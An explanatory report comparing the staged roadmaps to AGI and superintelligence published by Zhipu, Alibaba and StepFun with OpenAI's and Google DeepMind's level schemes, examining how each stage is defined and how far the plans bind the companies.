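# Chinese AI companies' staged roadmaps to AGI and superintelligence

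## What an AGI roadmap is, and which Chinese companies have published one

Several Chinese developers of large AI models have published ordered lists of the stages they expect on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, and ASI means AI that surpasses people across most or all of them. Zhipu, a Beijing company, had a list of five levels by December 2024. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, set out three stages in September 2025. StepFun, a younger firm in Shanghai, describes a path that includes building a world model, which predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions.

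The stages differ between companies. Both Zhipu and Alibaba use the term self-learning for AI that improves without people preparing its training material. Zhipu put self-learning at level four and surpassing people at level five, according to a list that QbitAI (2024), a Chinese technology outlet, printed with a talk by Zhipu's chief operating officer. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, put both into a single last stage. In autumn 2026, leaders of both companies discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods used to build AI, so each improvement helps produce the next. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, called it a critical pathway towards AGI, as Levi Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, while Wu presented it as the route to superintelligence, according to Li Xinma (李信马, 2026) in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*.

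### The terms

A roadmap is a published, ordered account of the stages a developer expects to go through. A ladder is a roadmap whose stages are ranked levels, each presented as building on the one below. Zhipu's five levels form a ladder. Other companies aim for AGI but have no roadmap. Ke Yang (可杨, 2026) reported in *巨浪已来，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* that Yan Junjie, who founded the developer MiniMax, told his staff in July 2026 that he would take no salary until AGI arrives. That pledge includes no stages leading to AGI.

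These companies build what the Chinese industry calls large models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). Developers set the parameters by training the network on huge amounts of text and, increasingly, on images, sound and video. A chatbot is a large model that answers users' messages. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by using tools, such as by searching the web, running code or tapping through a phone's menus.

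Companies define AGI differently. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has defined it as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that Goldman (2024) quotes in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. In the translated speech in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and said its purpose was to free people from 80% of routine work. Much economically valuable work is manual, so OpenAI's definition might require capable robots, while a system with no body could arguably meet Wu's. Wu's definition of ASI requires a system both to surpass human cognition and to be capable of improving itself, so a system that did only the first would not qualify.

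### Two Western schemes

OpenAI showed its employees a list of five levels on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS. The levels run as follows:

1. Chatbots: AI that converses in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions, for several days at a stretch, on a user's behalf.
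4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organisations: AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI's list of AGI levels dates from 2024, since news reports that July treated it as new. Some accounts date it to 2023, including TechNode's report on a 2025 talk in which Zhang Fan, Zhipu's chief operating officer, aligned his company with OpenAI's levels. The error may come from confusion with Google DeepMind's scheme, which appeared in 2023.

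At the July 2024 meeting, OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2, as Axios reported in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). Goldman noted that neither AGI nor ASI appears on the list. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would announce AGI at level 4, at level 5 or at a level it had not yet written down.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind went about the matter differently in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They graded each system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and separately on generality, meaning whether it does so in one narrow domain or across many. Performance has five grades. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for general systems:

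| Grade | What a general system must achieve |
|---|---|
| Emerging | The lowest grade, and the one that general systems of about 2024 had reached |
| Competent | The 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks |
| Expert | The 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | The 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues graded performance separately from generality, so they could give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a very high grade for performance while still classing it as narrow. They also applied the term AGI to general systems at even the lowest grade of performance, and classed the chatbots of the time, which had broad range but modest skill, as "Emerging AGI". They graded how much a system does without supervision on a third, separate scale.

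The scheme gives generality only two values, narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five degrees of breadth instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. A percentile also means little until someone chooses the tasks and the people to compare against. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the link between percentiles and levels still needs to be specified, and the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI would have to match.

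Still, one could at least measure a percentile, while "AI that can aid in invention" is much harder to define precisely. OpenAI's list does describe what comes next, which the DeepMind grid mostly leaves open.

### The three companies

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and began business in 2019. It makes the GLM family of models, many of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and TechNode described it as the first listed company anywhere whose core business is foundation models for AGI. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, speaks for the company on its long-term plans, and Zhang Fan presented the company's 2024 five-level roadmap. In July 2026 the company changed its registered English name from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to its stock-exchange notice,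 *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026). Its Chinese name stayed the same, and this report uses "Zhipu", which comes from that name, throughout.

Alibaba is by far the largest of the three and came to AI from online shopping and cloud computing. By September 2025 it had openly released more than 300 models in its Qwen family (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese), and Wu put their downloads at over 600 million. A year later its leading model was Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen 4 was in training, according to a company press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). Wu is the roadmap's spokesman. When he first presented it, he ran both the group and its cloud arm, which sells the computing power that the later stages would use.

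Jiang Daxin, a former global vice president of Microsoft, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023 and is its chief executive. Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026, responsible for strategy and technical direction, according to Zhidongxi (智东西) in *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). The same article reports that the company is preparing a Hong Kong listing at a proposed value of about US$12 billion. StepFun works across text, images, speech and video. Its Step 3.7 Flash, an open model from May 2026, can read charts and app screens directly. Jiang has said that AGI was the company's aim from the start, as Huanqiu (环球网) reported in *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元*.

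### Four ways to define a stage

The published roadmaps use four kinds of fact to determine whether a system has entered a given stage.

The most familiar kind of stage is defined by what a system can do. OpenAI's "agents" level and the third level of Zhipu's 2024 list, tool use, are both capabilities. An outsider can check a capability by giving the system a task, though people will argue about which tasks to set and how often the system may fail.

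A stage can also be defined by how the system learns, as in Zhipu's self-learning level and the "self-iteration" in Alibaba's last stage. The company holds most of the evidence that a system has reached such a stage. Alibaba announced in September 2026 that Qwen3.8-Max had spent a month running its own training experiments, through 33 cycles, and that its score on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis had risen from 40 to 45. Anyone can look up the score, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Alibaba for whether the model did all the work behind the increase.

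Access to data can also define a stage. Wu's last stage requires AI to connect directly to raw data from the physical world, because in most fields it now has only what people have written down. His example was a carmaker planning next year's model. Today an AI would see customer surveys, but Wu thinks that with all the vehicle's underlying data it could design a far better car than a human team would. This is a slightly strange marker because it describes what goes into the system, and a system could have all this data and use it poorly.

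Finally, stages can be defined by how the system relates to people. Wu labelled his three stages learning from humans, assisting humans and surpassing humans. These labels are hard to apply because the stage depends on which humans are meant. The same coding model may surpass a beginner and assist a specialist. The percentiles used by Morris and colleagues are partly an attempt to specify which people to compare a system with.

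Roadmaps tend to mix these criteria. In Zhipu's 2024 roadmap, the first three levels are capabilities (language, complex problems, tools), the fourth is a way of learning, and the fifth is a comparison with people. When a roadmap mixes criteria, a system may not meet them in the listed order. A model might run part of its own training, which sounds like Zhipu's level four, while still failing to navigate a phone's menus, which Zhipu counts under level three. The mixture also means that "stage three" at one company is not equivalent to "level three" at another.

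### Where the roadmaps appear, and how far they bind

Wu gave Alibaba's stages in a keynote on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event. Much of the speech promoted the cloud business. He predicted that only five or six giant AI clouds would survive worldwide and presented Alibaba's as a contender. He committed to spending RMB 380 billion on AI infrastructure over three years but gave no dates for the stages. Six weeks later, at a conference in Wuzhen, he listed the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025). In September he had called the middle stage "autonomous action".

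Talks and interviews are even less exact, because they usually reach readers through an editor. QbitAI edited Zhang Fan's talk before publishing it, though it said it had kept his meaning, and TechNode's report of his later talk gives the wrong year for OpenAI's levels. StepFun's path comes largely from Jiang's talks and interviews, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

A letter to staff carries more weight inside a company because it can redirect researchers and computing power. On 11 July 2026, Tang sent one announcing a "Touch High Plan" with four lines of research, and wrote that "Anything short of the summit is failure", as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. Management can drop such a plan at any time, and the letter does not have the standing of a board decision, since Tang was not among the nine directors Zhipu named in its stock-exchange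 notice three days later.

Filings are the most reliable of these documents, because a listed company and its directors can face legal consequences for false statements in them. Zimubang (字母榜) reports in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) that Zhipu placed new shares worth HK$31.375 billion two days before Tang's letter, and announced that it would spend the money by the end of 2027. Zimubang plausibly reads the letter as an account of where that money will go. This gives investors an amount and a deadline to check, but spending the money on time would not show that Zhipu was closer to AGI.

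## Zhipu's five levels of 2024 and its different ladder of 2026

Zhipu has published two lists of five stages. Zhang Fan gave one at a conference in December 2024, and the company gave the other to its shareholders in August 2026. Both begin with conversation, but the 2024 list ends with AI that investigates the laws of science, and the 2026 list ends with AI that works towards long-term objectives without supervision. Tang Jie and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, have also described the path in ways that match neither list exactly.

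### The levels of December 2024

Most of Zhang Fan's talk at QbitAI's conference was about how businesses could use large models. He introduced the levels as Zhipu's understanding of the scale OpenAI had already announced.

Level one is language, which he thought the company already handled very well. Models could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Level two is solving complex problems. His example was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He borrowed psychologists' distinction between System 1, quick and intuitive thought, and System 2, slow and deliberate thought. A level-two model breaks the problem into parts before answering.

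Level three is tool use. Hard questions often require information the model lacks, so it must keep exchanging data with the outside world as it works. Zhang described two ways to do this. One is function calling, in which the model turns a need into a structured request to another program, which returns the data. The other is an agent Zhipu had released that operates the screens of phones, computers and even cars as a person would. Function calling works only with software that has an interface for programs, while an agent that reads screens can in principle use any software a person can. He said the agent could finish tasks of several dozen steps across different apps.

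Zhang explained level four, self-learning, with an imaginary graph. Human intelligence is a horizontal line, and machine intelligence is a curve that rises as people label data, which means attaching the right answers to examples. Once the curve reaches the line, he asked, how are people supposed to label the data, and where will the machine get more knowledge? This is a good argument that AI can't go far beyond people without some form of self-learning, but a weaker one for making self-learning the fourth level, because a model can learn from results that a computer checks, such as whether a program runs, long before it matches human intelligence.

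Zhang admitted that level five had no very clear definition yet. The direction was for AI to surpass people and be able to take on ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world.

He thought the field had made some progress on most of these steps. Language was nearly done, o1 had shown that level two was possible, and Zhipu had products at level three. He said the company was trying to solve level four with two projects, GLM-Zero and GLM-OS. He gave no test for any of the levels, so "progress" could mean anything from a research prototype to a working product.

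GLM-OS is an example of the difficulty. *GLM*, Tang's 2024 slide deck, shows it as a computing system with a large model at its centre. The text the model can hold in view at once serves as the system's memory, and a knowledge base serves as its disk. Most of the components also appear on Tang's slide about teaching models to use tools: function calls, a web browser, Python, and a loop of planning, acting, getting feedback and refining. For GLM-OS he added memory, self-reflection and the plan-do-check-act cycle from management. On this evidence, GLM-OS was an elaborate version of level three with some features of level four.

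It is also unclear where AGI falls on the list. QbitAI presented the five as levels of AGI, but Zhang brought up ASI while explaining level four, and level five is by definition beyond human ability. Although Zhang didn't say so, AGI should arrive around level four if self-learning becomes necessary when the machine's curve meets the human line.

### Versions from Tang Jie and the annual results

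Tang had been drawing up stages for longer than that. In *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models"), a slide deck from about August 2023, he set out a ten-year plan with four deadlines:

- Within one year, match OpenAI and ChatGPT with technology that Zhipu's side fully owns. AI learns language.
- Within three years, innovate in models that handle many tasks and many kinds of data, and make their output trustworthy and explainable. AI learns to use tools.
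- Within five years, give machines the ability to reflect and make decisions, and put AI into physical bodies. AI learns to collaborate.
- Within ten years, reach AGI. Machines express emotion, discover scientific laws and have an early form of consciousness.

Counting from 2023, that puts tool use in 2026, collaboration in 2028 and AGI in 2033. Language and tools appear in the same order as in Zhang Fan's list, and scientific discovery is again at the end. But this roadmap has no separate stage for hard reasoning, and its goal of AGI includes emotion and consciousness, which Zhang did not mention.

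Zhang's wording for level five seems to come from Tang. On the closing slide of the 2024 deck, Tang suggested that AI would teach itself, go from GPT to "GPT-zero", surpass people in every respect, and perhaps investigate the laws of science and the origin of the world. The "zero" probably alludes to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Tang treated all of this as one step, in which self-learning leads to superintelligence, while Zhang split it into levels four and five.

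Tang expected the change on that slide to come "soon", which he defined as 5 to 20 years from 2023, or between 2028 and 2043. The early end of that range is five years before the AGI deadline in his ten-year plan. A research plan and a forecast don't have to agree, but it would be strange for superintelligence to arrive before AGI. The most likely explanation is that Tang used "AGI" in the plan to mean something more like a complete artificial mind.

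In January 2026, at a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University co-hosted, he described the path again, this time as five layers of thinking. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the first layer is knowledge that a model memorises, as a child does from books. Next comes reasoning, then self-reflection and self-learning, then self-awareness, and at the last level perhaps consciousness. By self-awareness he meant that a machine could explain why it had produced a piece of content, what it is and what its goals are. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether large models could ever do this, and said he leaned somewhat towards thinking they could.

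The layers do not include tool use, which Zhang had ranked third, because Tang was using human cognition as his model. But elsewhere in the speech, he said that once AI could complete long tasks on people's phones and computers, it would have an occupation, as a worker does. That idea is much closer to the ladder Zhipu published seven months later.

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published in March 2026, contains another sequence. It starts with vibe coding, in which a person describes a program loosely and accepts what the model writes. The second stage is "Agentic Engineering", in which the model carries out a whole software project, and the third is digital engineers that plan, perceive their surroundings and improve themselves. The last is long-horizon tasks, which take an agent hours, days or longer and require planning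 and recovery from errors. The company credited itself with completing the move to Agentic Engineering in 2025, but also listed that move among the changes to expect in 2026. It may have meant that the rest of the industry would follow, but this is a loose way to describe a stage. The company also put self-improvement before long-horizon tasks, an order it did not keep in August.

### How to define AGI

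Zhang Peng has argued that the path to AGI depends on how one defines it. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu, asked him whether people could ever reach AGI or only keep approaching it. Zhang replied that AGI had no authoritative definition, but that people would in all likelihood achieve it if they defined it sensibly. He said the real question was how long that would take.

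Zhang's model for a sensible definition was Alan Turing's, which defined intelligence by behaviour. He said people often approach AGI in the same way, for example by counting AI as AGI once it reaches the average human level across various capabilities. A developer can then work backwards to the technical abilities a system needs in order to match people.

To book a business trip, for example, an average employee reads the request, compares flights on several websites, remembers that the traveller hates early departures and notices when a date is wrong. A system that does this work therefore needs language, some reasoning, the ability to use software, memory and a way to catch errors. Most of these abilities fall within the first three of Zhang Fan's levels, and none involves discovering laws of physics, which average people don't do either.

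The method is sound, but whether a system qualifies as AGI depends almost entirely on which behaviour is chosen as the test. If passing the Turing test were enough, then by Zhang Fan's account level one had more or less qualified in 2024. Zhipu has since set a far more demanding goal than matching the average person. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company described AGI as "the sum total of human intelligence" and said it should ultimately be able to produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity.

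Almost no human has ever met that standard, and a system could match the average person at every office task and still fall far short of it. The relativity part suggests a behavioural test. Zimubang mentions one from a Google report of June 2026, in which an AI is given all the information available in Einstein's time to see whether it can derive general relativity by itself. "The sum total of human intelligence" is harder to test. It might mean matching the best specialist in every field, or matching what all those specialists could do together, which is much harder.

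### The ladder of August 2026

Zhipu said developers can climb its new ladder only one rung at a time. Each rung has a product, and developers must pass a technical threshold to reach each rung above the lowest.

| Rung | What the model delivers | Threshold for reaching the rung |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A single response | None |
| Coding | Code that runs | Checkable results |
| Agent | A finished chain of many steps, with tools | Long-horizon planning and recovery from errors |
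| Co-work | Work that a professional can review | Enough reliability that professionals review the work and do not redo it |
| Autonomous AI | Continuous operation towards long-term objectives, without human supervision | The ability to judge whether its own outputs are correct |

Whether a result can be checked depends more on the task than on the model. Code either runs or it doesn't, as the company put it, while there is no such simple test for a good conversation. This matters to developers mainly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training process rewards good results, so a person or a program has to recognise them. A computer can run code thousands of times without a person judging each result. Zhipu chose software as its way up the ladder for this reason, and expected the abilities a model learns from coding to carry over to cybersecurity, data analysis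 and other professional work.

Tang gave an example of how this works in his January talk, as translated by ChinaTalk. After Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users asked it to produce a game in the style of *Plants vs. Zombies* from one prompt, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu's researchers then collected a large number of programming environments, where a model can act and a computer can check the results. They used these for reinforcement learning, along with some worked examples. Tang credited the method with good scores on a standard test of software repair.

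Planning and error recovery separate Coding from Agent because small mistakes compound over many steps. Zhipu said that cybersecurity work can require completing twenty steps in a row without a break. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it will finish about 36% of its attempts (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it will finish about 60%, even if its first-try accuracy on each step stays at 95%.

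The test that separates Agent from Co-work is what a professional is willing to do, which depends on both how good the model's work is and how long it takes to check. Suppose she needs R hours to review the work and D hours to do the job herself, and the model's work is good with probability p. If she reviews everything and redoes only the bad work, she spends R + (1 − p)D hours on average, which is less than D whenever p is greater than R/D. So if a job takes eight hours and a review takes one, the model saves her time on average even if it succeeds only one time in five.

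On time alone, then, the threshold is low. It rises with the harm a missed error could do and with how hard errors are to find. Zhipu said that cybersecurity had entered "the co-work validation phase" and that law and other fields were at an early stage. Ease of checking may partly explain the difference, since a reviewer can confirm a reported software flaw by reproducing it, while checking a legal argument can take nearly as long as writing one.

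It had its own criteria for choosing where to try Co-work next: how much reasoning and planning the work demands, how much computing and human help a task uses, and how much a finished task is worth. Only the first is about intelligence in the usual sense.

The threshold for Autonomous AI again depends on checking, but now the model must check its own work. A model that has misunderstood a job may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks the result. Zhipu partly avoids this when it makes training data by having one model review what another produces. The company then applies fixed rules, runs the code and has people do some spot checks. For software that will run in a business for months, some important results may appear only after the model has marked the job as finished.

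Zhipu placed its own work between Coding and Co-work in the first half of 2026. It considered coding "fully traversed", meaning that its models had progressed from suggesting lines of code to writing whole files and then to carrying out complete engineering projects. But carrying out a complete project requires planning, tools and error recovery, which belong to the Agent rung. "Coding" therefore refers to both a rung and a field of work in which a model can climb several rungs.

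That makes the strict order doubtful. In 2024, well before Zhipu considered coding complete, Zhang Fan was already presenting an agent that performed dozens of steps across phone apps. The order could still hold if that agent was too unreliable to count, but only if the ladder ranks dependable, saleable products rather than abilities. Zhipu's text partly supports that reading, because the company warned that the business model for a level does not hold where a model cannot cross a threshold.

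### One software fault on every rung

Suppose that an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for the same order.

On the Chat rung, the owner describes the problem and asks for likely causes. The model replies that the customer may be pressing the button twice, or that the server may be resending the payment request when the bank is slow to answer. It suggests giving every order a unique number. The owner has to find out whether the advice works.

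On the Coding rung, a test can check the model's work, but passing the test doesn't always mean the problem is solved. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that refuses a second payment for the same order number. The model writes the function and a test that submits one order twice. If the real fault is in another part of the system, the test can pass while customers keep losing money.

On the Agent rung, the programmer gives the model access to the shop's code and a copy of its database and asks it to stop the double charges. The model reproduces the fault, traces it to slow replies from the bank and changes four files. It runs all the shop's tests and finds that refunds no longer work. It undoes one change, tries another and runs the tests again.

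On the Co-work rung, the model hands over the repaired code with its evidence for what caused the fault, a list of the customers affected and a plan for reversing the change. A senior engineer reviews it for an hour, asks for one correction and releases it. If she had to investigate the cause from scratch, the model would still be on the Agent rung, however good its code was.

On the Autonomous AI rung, the shop gives the model the lasting objective of charging every customer the right amount. Months later, the bank changes how it reports delays and the double charges return. Without being asked, the model detects them, writes a repair, judges it correct and releases it, with nobody checking that judgment.

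### The Touch High plan

A month before the ladder appeared, Tang set out Zhipu's research plan for the next two years in a letter to staff. Three of the plan's four priorities, long-horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems and self-improvement, correspond to what Zimubang calls mountains between today's models and AGI. The fourth is safety governance, on the grounds that AI that achieves the other three will need limits.

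Tang had argued for long-horizon tasks in a May 2026 post, calling them the year's most likely breakthrough. He compared today's model to a knowledgeable adviser and the future one to an employee who receives a goal and works on it for hours, weeks or longer. His example was a hacker looking for a flaw in a program, who has to read the code, build a test environment, try different attacks, rule out false alarms and verify what is left. AI may have no more talent for this than a leading hacker, but it can run all day and in thousands of copies. According to an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, he also said in the same period that a system must perceive its environment to complete long tasks, so agents need models that handle images and sound as well as text.

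The company was more cautious about durations in August. It told shareholders that the frontier was engineering work lasting hours and that the next step was days. As evidence that further training helps, it compared GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture and number of parameters. Zhipu had spent a month expanding only the post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, in which it learns to reason, follow instructions or act. GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks in a coding evaluation. The comparison is useful because so little else changed, but it covers only coding and relies on Zhipu's own test.

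Autonomous agent systems are groups of agents that work together. The Standard describes the goal as "digital employees" that debate, collaborate, review code and allocate resources by themselves. One agent might plan while others search, write code or test it, and on a very large job another might only distribute computing power. Tang used to talk about one-person companies, in which one person directs many AIs. He now expects there may be companies with no people, according to Zimubang. Zimubang sensibly objects that adding agents also adds confusion, repeated work and errors that agents reinforce in one another. Somebody or something has to decide who divides the work, grants permissions and checks the results. In August Zhipu likewise said that the difficulty lay less in intelligence than in reliability and in keeping records that people can audit.

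Full self-training means that AI runs the training process. Engineers now collect data, write code, run experiments and study the results, and Tang wants models to take over these jobs step by step. The main method is self-play, in which one model sets and answers problems while another finds the mistakes and gives a score. It works best in code, mathematics and games, where results are easy to verify. It might use more computing power than ordinary training but would take less of the engineers' time. By August Zhipu was calling this its technical vision, in which each generation of GLM would learn in environments that the previous generation had built.

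Reports translate the name of the safety priority as "ultimate security governance" or, in TechNode's version, "extreme safety governance". The aim is to strengthen constraints as the model becomes more capable. Tang proposed two layers of protection. First, developers would build human ethics, social norms and laws into the model's objectives during training, rather than rely on filters that block particular words afterwards. Second, researchers would study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify which internal parts of a model produce a given decision.

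The case for this follows from the other three priorities. A model that works for weeks can keep acting on a mistake, a group of agents can amplify it, and a model that trains itself may come to make decisions in ways even its developers don't understand. Interpretability is a reasonable response to the last problem in particular, because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation of itself.

The promised scale is hard to believe without more detail. Zimubang reports that Tang would put resources on the order of ten billion into interpretability but gives neither a currency nor a period. If he meant yuan, the sum is nearly five times what Zhipu spent on all research and development in the first half of 2026. The August announcement has a good deal about safety, including attack tests by outside security teams, independent assessment before the company releases a model's parameters, and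 restricted access to the most sensitive cybersecurity abilities, but nothing about interpretability.

Zhipu committed to leaving the final judgement of capabilities and risks to people, however much of the training system models come to build. Outside institutions are to carry out their own evaluations, and the company said that this division of labour would not change as models improve. This is hard to reconcile with the highest level of the ladder, where an autonomous system judges whether its own work is correct while people judge whether the system is safe, because a mistake in the work can also be a safety problem. In the shop example, the model would already have released a wrong repair to the payment system by the time people assessed it.

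Zhipu's practice of publishing its models' parameters creates another difficulty. Zimubang notes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has long objected that a developer cannot withdraw such a model, monitor its users or repair it after release. Zhipu responds that it tests and hardens the model beforehand, and argues that openness lets outsiders examine a model's safety. Both points have some merit. But a constraint meant to grow with capability must be in the model when it is released, because afterwards Zhipu can restrict only the copies it runs itself. None of the ladder's four thresholds is a safety test, so under the ladder Zhipu could move up a rung even if its safety work fell behind.

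### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Zhipu had abandoned few of the ideas in its 2024 levels by its August 2026 announcement, but several were no longer steps on its ladder.

| Idea | Place in December 2024 | Place in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Level one | Chat |
| Solving complex problems | Level two | No rung; part of the work on several rungs |
| Use of tools | Level three | Agent |
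| Self-learning | Level four | The company's "technical vision", outside the ladder |
| Original scientific knowledge | Level five | The description of AGI, outside the ladder |
| Checkable code | None | Coding |
| Work that professionals will accept | None | Co-work |
| Long operation without supervision | None | Autonomous AI |

The most important change is in the role of self-learning. In 2024 it was a level that a system would reach after learning to use tools. In 2026 it is a way to produce better models for any level. The newer view matches training practice better, since a company can use models to prepare training material for other models while its products are still at the Coding or Agent level. It also avoids the weakness in Zhang Fan's argument, which tied self-learning to the moment when machines catch up with people.

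Self-learning is still connected to the top of the ladder. Zhipu wrote that the quality of the data a model generates now depends on how well models can verify it. Autonomous AI depends on a model's ability to judge its own work. Progress in verification would therefore help with both self-learning and autonomous AI.

The 2026 ladder no longer has a stage for surpassing people. Its Co-work stage depends on whether a professional accepts the model's work, not on whether the model is better than the professional. The ladder also leaves out the emotion, self-awareness and consciousness that Tang had included, and the physical bodies he had planned for 2028. The company wrote the ladder to explain where its revenue comes from, and customers would have little reason to pay separately for most of the omitted items.

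Zhipu has not said that the 2026 ladder replaces the 2024 levels, though there is some reason to think it does. The company called the ladder the evolution of model capabilities, and put its description of AGI under the heading "Why this order". The 2026 version is the better guide to what Zhipu is trying to build next, because it at least gives a threshold for each step.

Yet the new ladder stops short of the company's own goal. A model could fit the description of Autonomous AI by running the shop's payments faultlessly for ten years, without producing any original knowledge. Zhipu hasn't described a rung between that and a new theory of relativity. The 2024 levels did cover that distance, though only with one undefined level. On the whole, the new ladder replaces the lower three levels of 2024 with more exact ones, but it serves a different purpose from the upper two. Zhang Fan listed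 the abilities AI would need to match and then surpass people, whereas Zhipu's 2026 ladder lists the kinds of work customers could hand over, in the order the company expected to be able to sell them.

The same system can therefore rank quite differently on the two lists. An agent that prepares accounts well enough for an accountant to sign, but learns nothing from doing so, would be at level three on the 2024 list and at Co-work, one rung from the top, on the 2026 list. A research system that designed its own training and kept improving, but still needed an expert to check its results, would reach level four on the 2024 list but no higher than Co-work on the 2026 list.

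## Alibaba's three stages to superintelligence

Alibaba aims to go beyond AGI. In his September 2025 keynote, Eddie Wu said that AGI would be only a beginning and that AI would then advance to ASI. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence. Zhipu's leaders had discussed superintelligence in 2024, so the claim is true only if Zhipu was too small to count as major.

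### Why AGI is a beginning

Wu expects AGI to do 80% of people's routine work, leaving them free to create and explore. He expects ASI to provide "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" to work on unsolved problems in medicine, new materials, sustainable energy, the climate and interstellar travel. Wu does not treat AGI as the goal because automating work that people already know how to do would not solve these problems. Automating all of a hospital's paperwork, for example, would make it cheaper to run but bring it no closer to a new cure.

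*Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that AGI could automate as much as 80% of existing jobs, but the transcript applies the figure to routine work. That is a much weaker claim, because a nurse whose paperwork disappeared would still have a job. Translations also differ on Wu's definition of AGI. Geopolitechs has "human-like" general cognitive abilities, while ChinaTalk has "human-level". Only "human-level" sets a standard of performance, because a system could think about the same range of things as a person but handle most of them badly.

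Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable. He mainly cited how quickly models had improved, from high-school to PhD level within a few years, and the growth in demand. He said that the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was doubling every two or three months. That growth shows that people find the models useful, but not that developers can solve the remaining problems.

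### The stages in the 2025 keynote

| Stage | AI's relation to people | What Wu says drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | Learns from them | Digitised human knowledge |
| Autonomous action | Assists them | Tool use and coding |
| Self-iteration | Surpasses them | Raw data from the real world, and self-learning |

Wu says the internet made the emergence of intelligence possible because, over several decades, people put nearly all their knowledge into digital form. Large models trained on that text learned to converse, work out what a person wants and answer questions, and gradually became able to reason through several steps. He cited gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a sign of this progress. Human text probably doesn't fully explain those medals, because developers also use reinforcement learning on problems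 whose answers a computer can check. Models therefore learn partly from their own attempts, which means the first stage already included a little of what Wu reserves for the last.

In the autonomous action stage, people set a goal, and AI breaks it into parts and carries them out. Models can use tools to operate other software and even physical devices. Wu compared the arrival of this ability to the point when tools sped up human evolution.

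Wu put just as much weight on coding. He said that agents in 2025 mostly handled short, standardised tasks and would need to write their own programs to take on long, complicated ones. This reasoning is sound. For example, if no existing software can match a warehouse's deliveries with its invoices, an agent that can code can write the missing tool, while one that can only use existing tools has to stop. Zhipu also made coding central to its ladder, but mainly because a computer can check code and so provide good training. Wu's claim that coding agents could "in theory solve infinitely complex problems" goes too far, since many problems are hard for reasons other than a lack of software.

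Wu placed the industry in this second stage. He said that agents and robots might one day outnumber people, and that their spread would connect AI to most real-world settings and data. That would create the conditions for self-iteration.

### The car company

One of the two requirements for self-iteration is raw data. Wu noted that AI had advanced fastest in content creation, mathematics and coding. He thought this was because people define all the knowledge in these fields and express it as text, so a model has access to all of it. In most other fields, a model has only people's summaries.

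In his carmaker example, managers now decide which features to add or keep after many rounds of customer surveys and internal meetings, and an AI with the vehicle's underlying data could do far better. For instance, buyers might say in a survey that they want a sportier car, while the vehicles' records show that most owners never leave the gentlest driving mode and many turn the heating up at once because the cabin takes too long to warm. A designer with those records would spend money on the heater.

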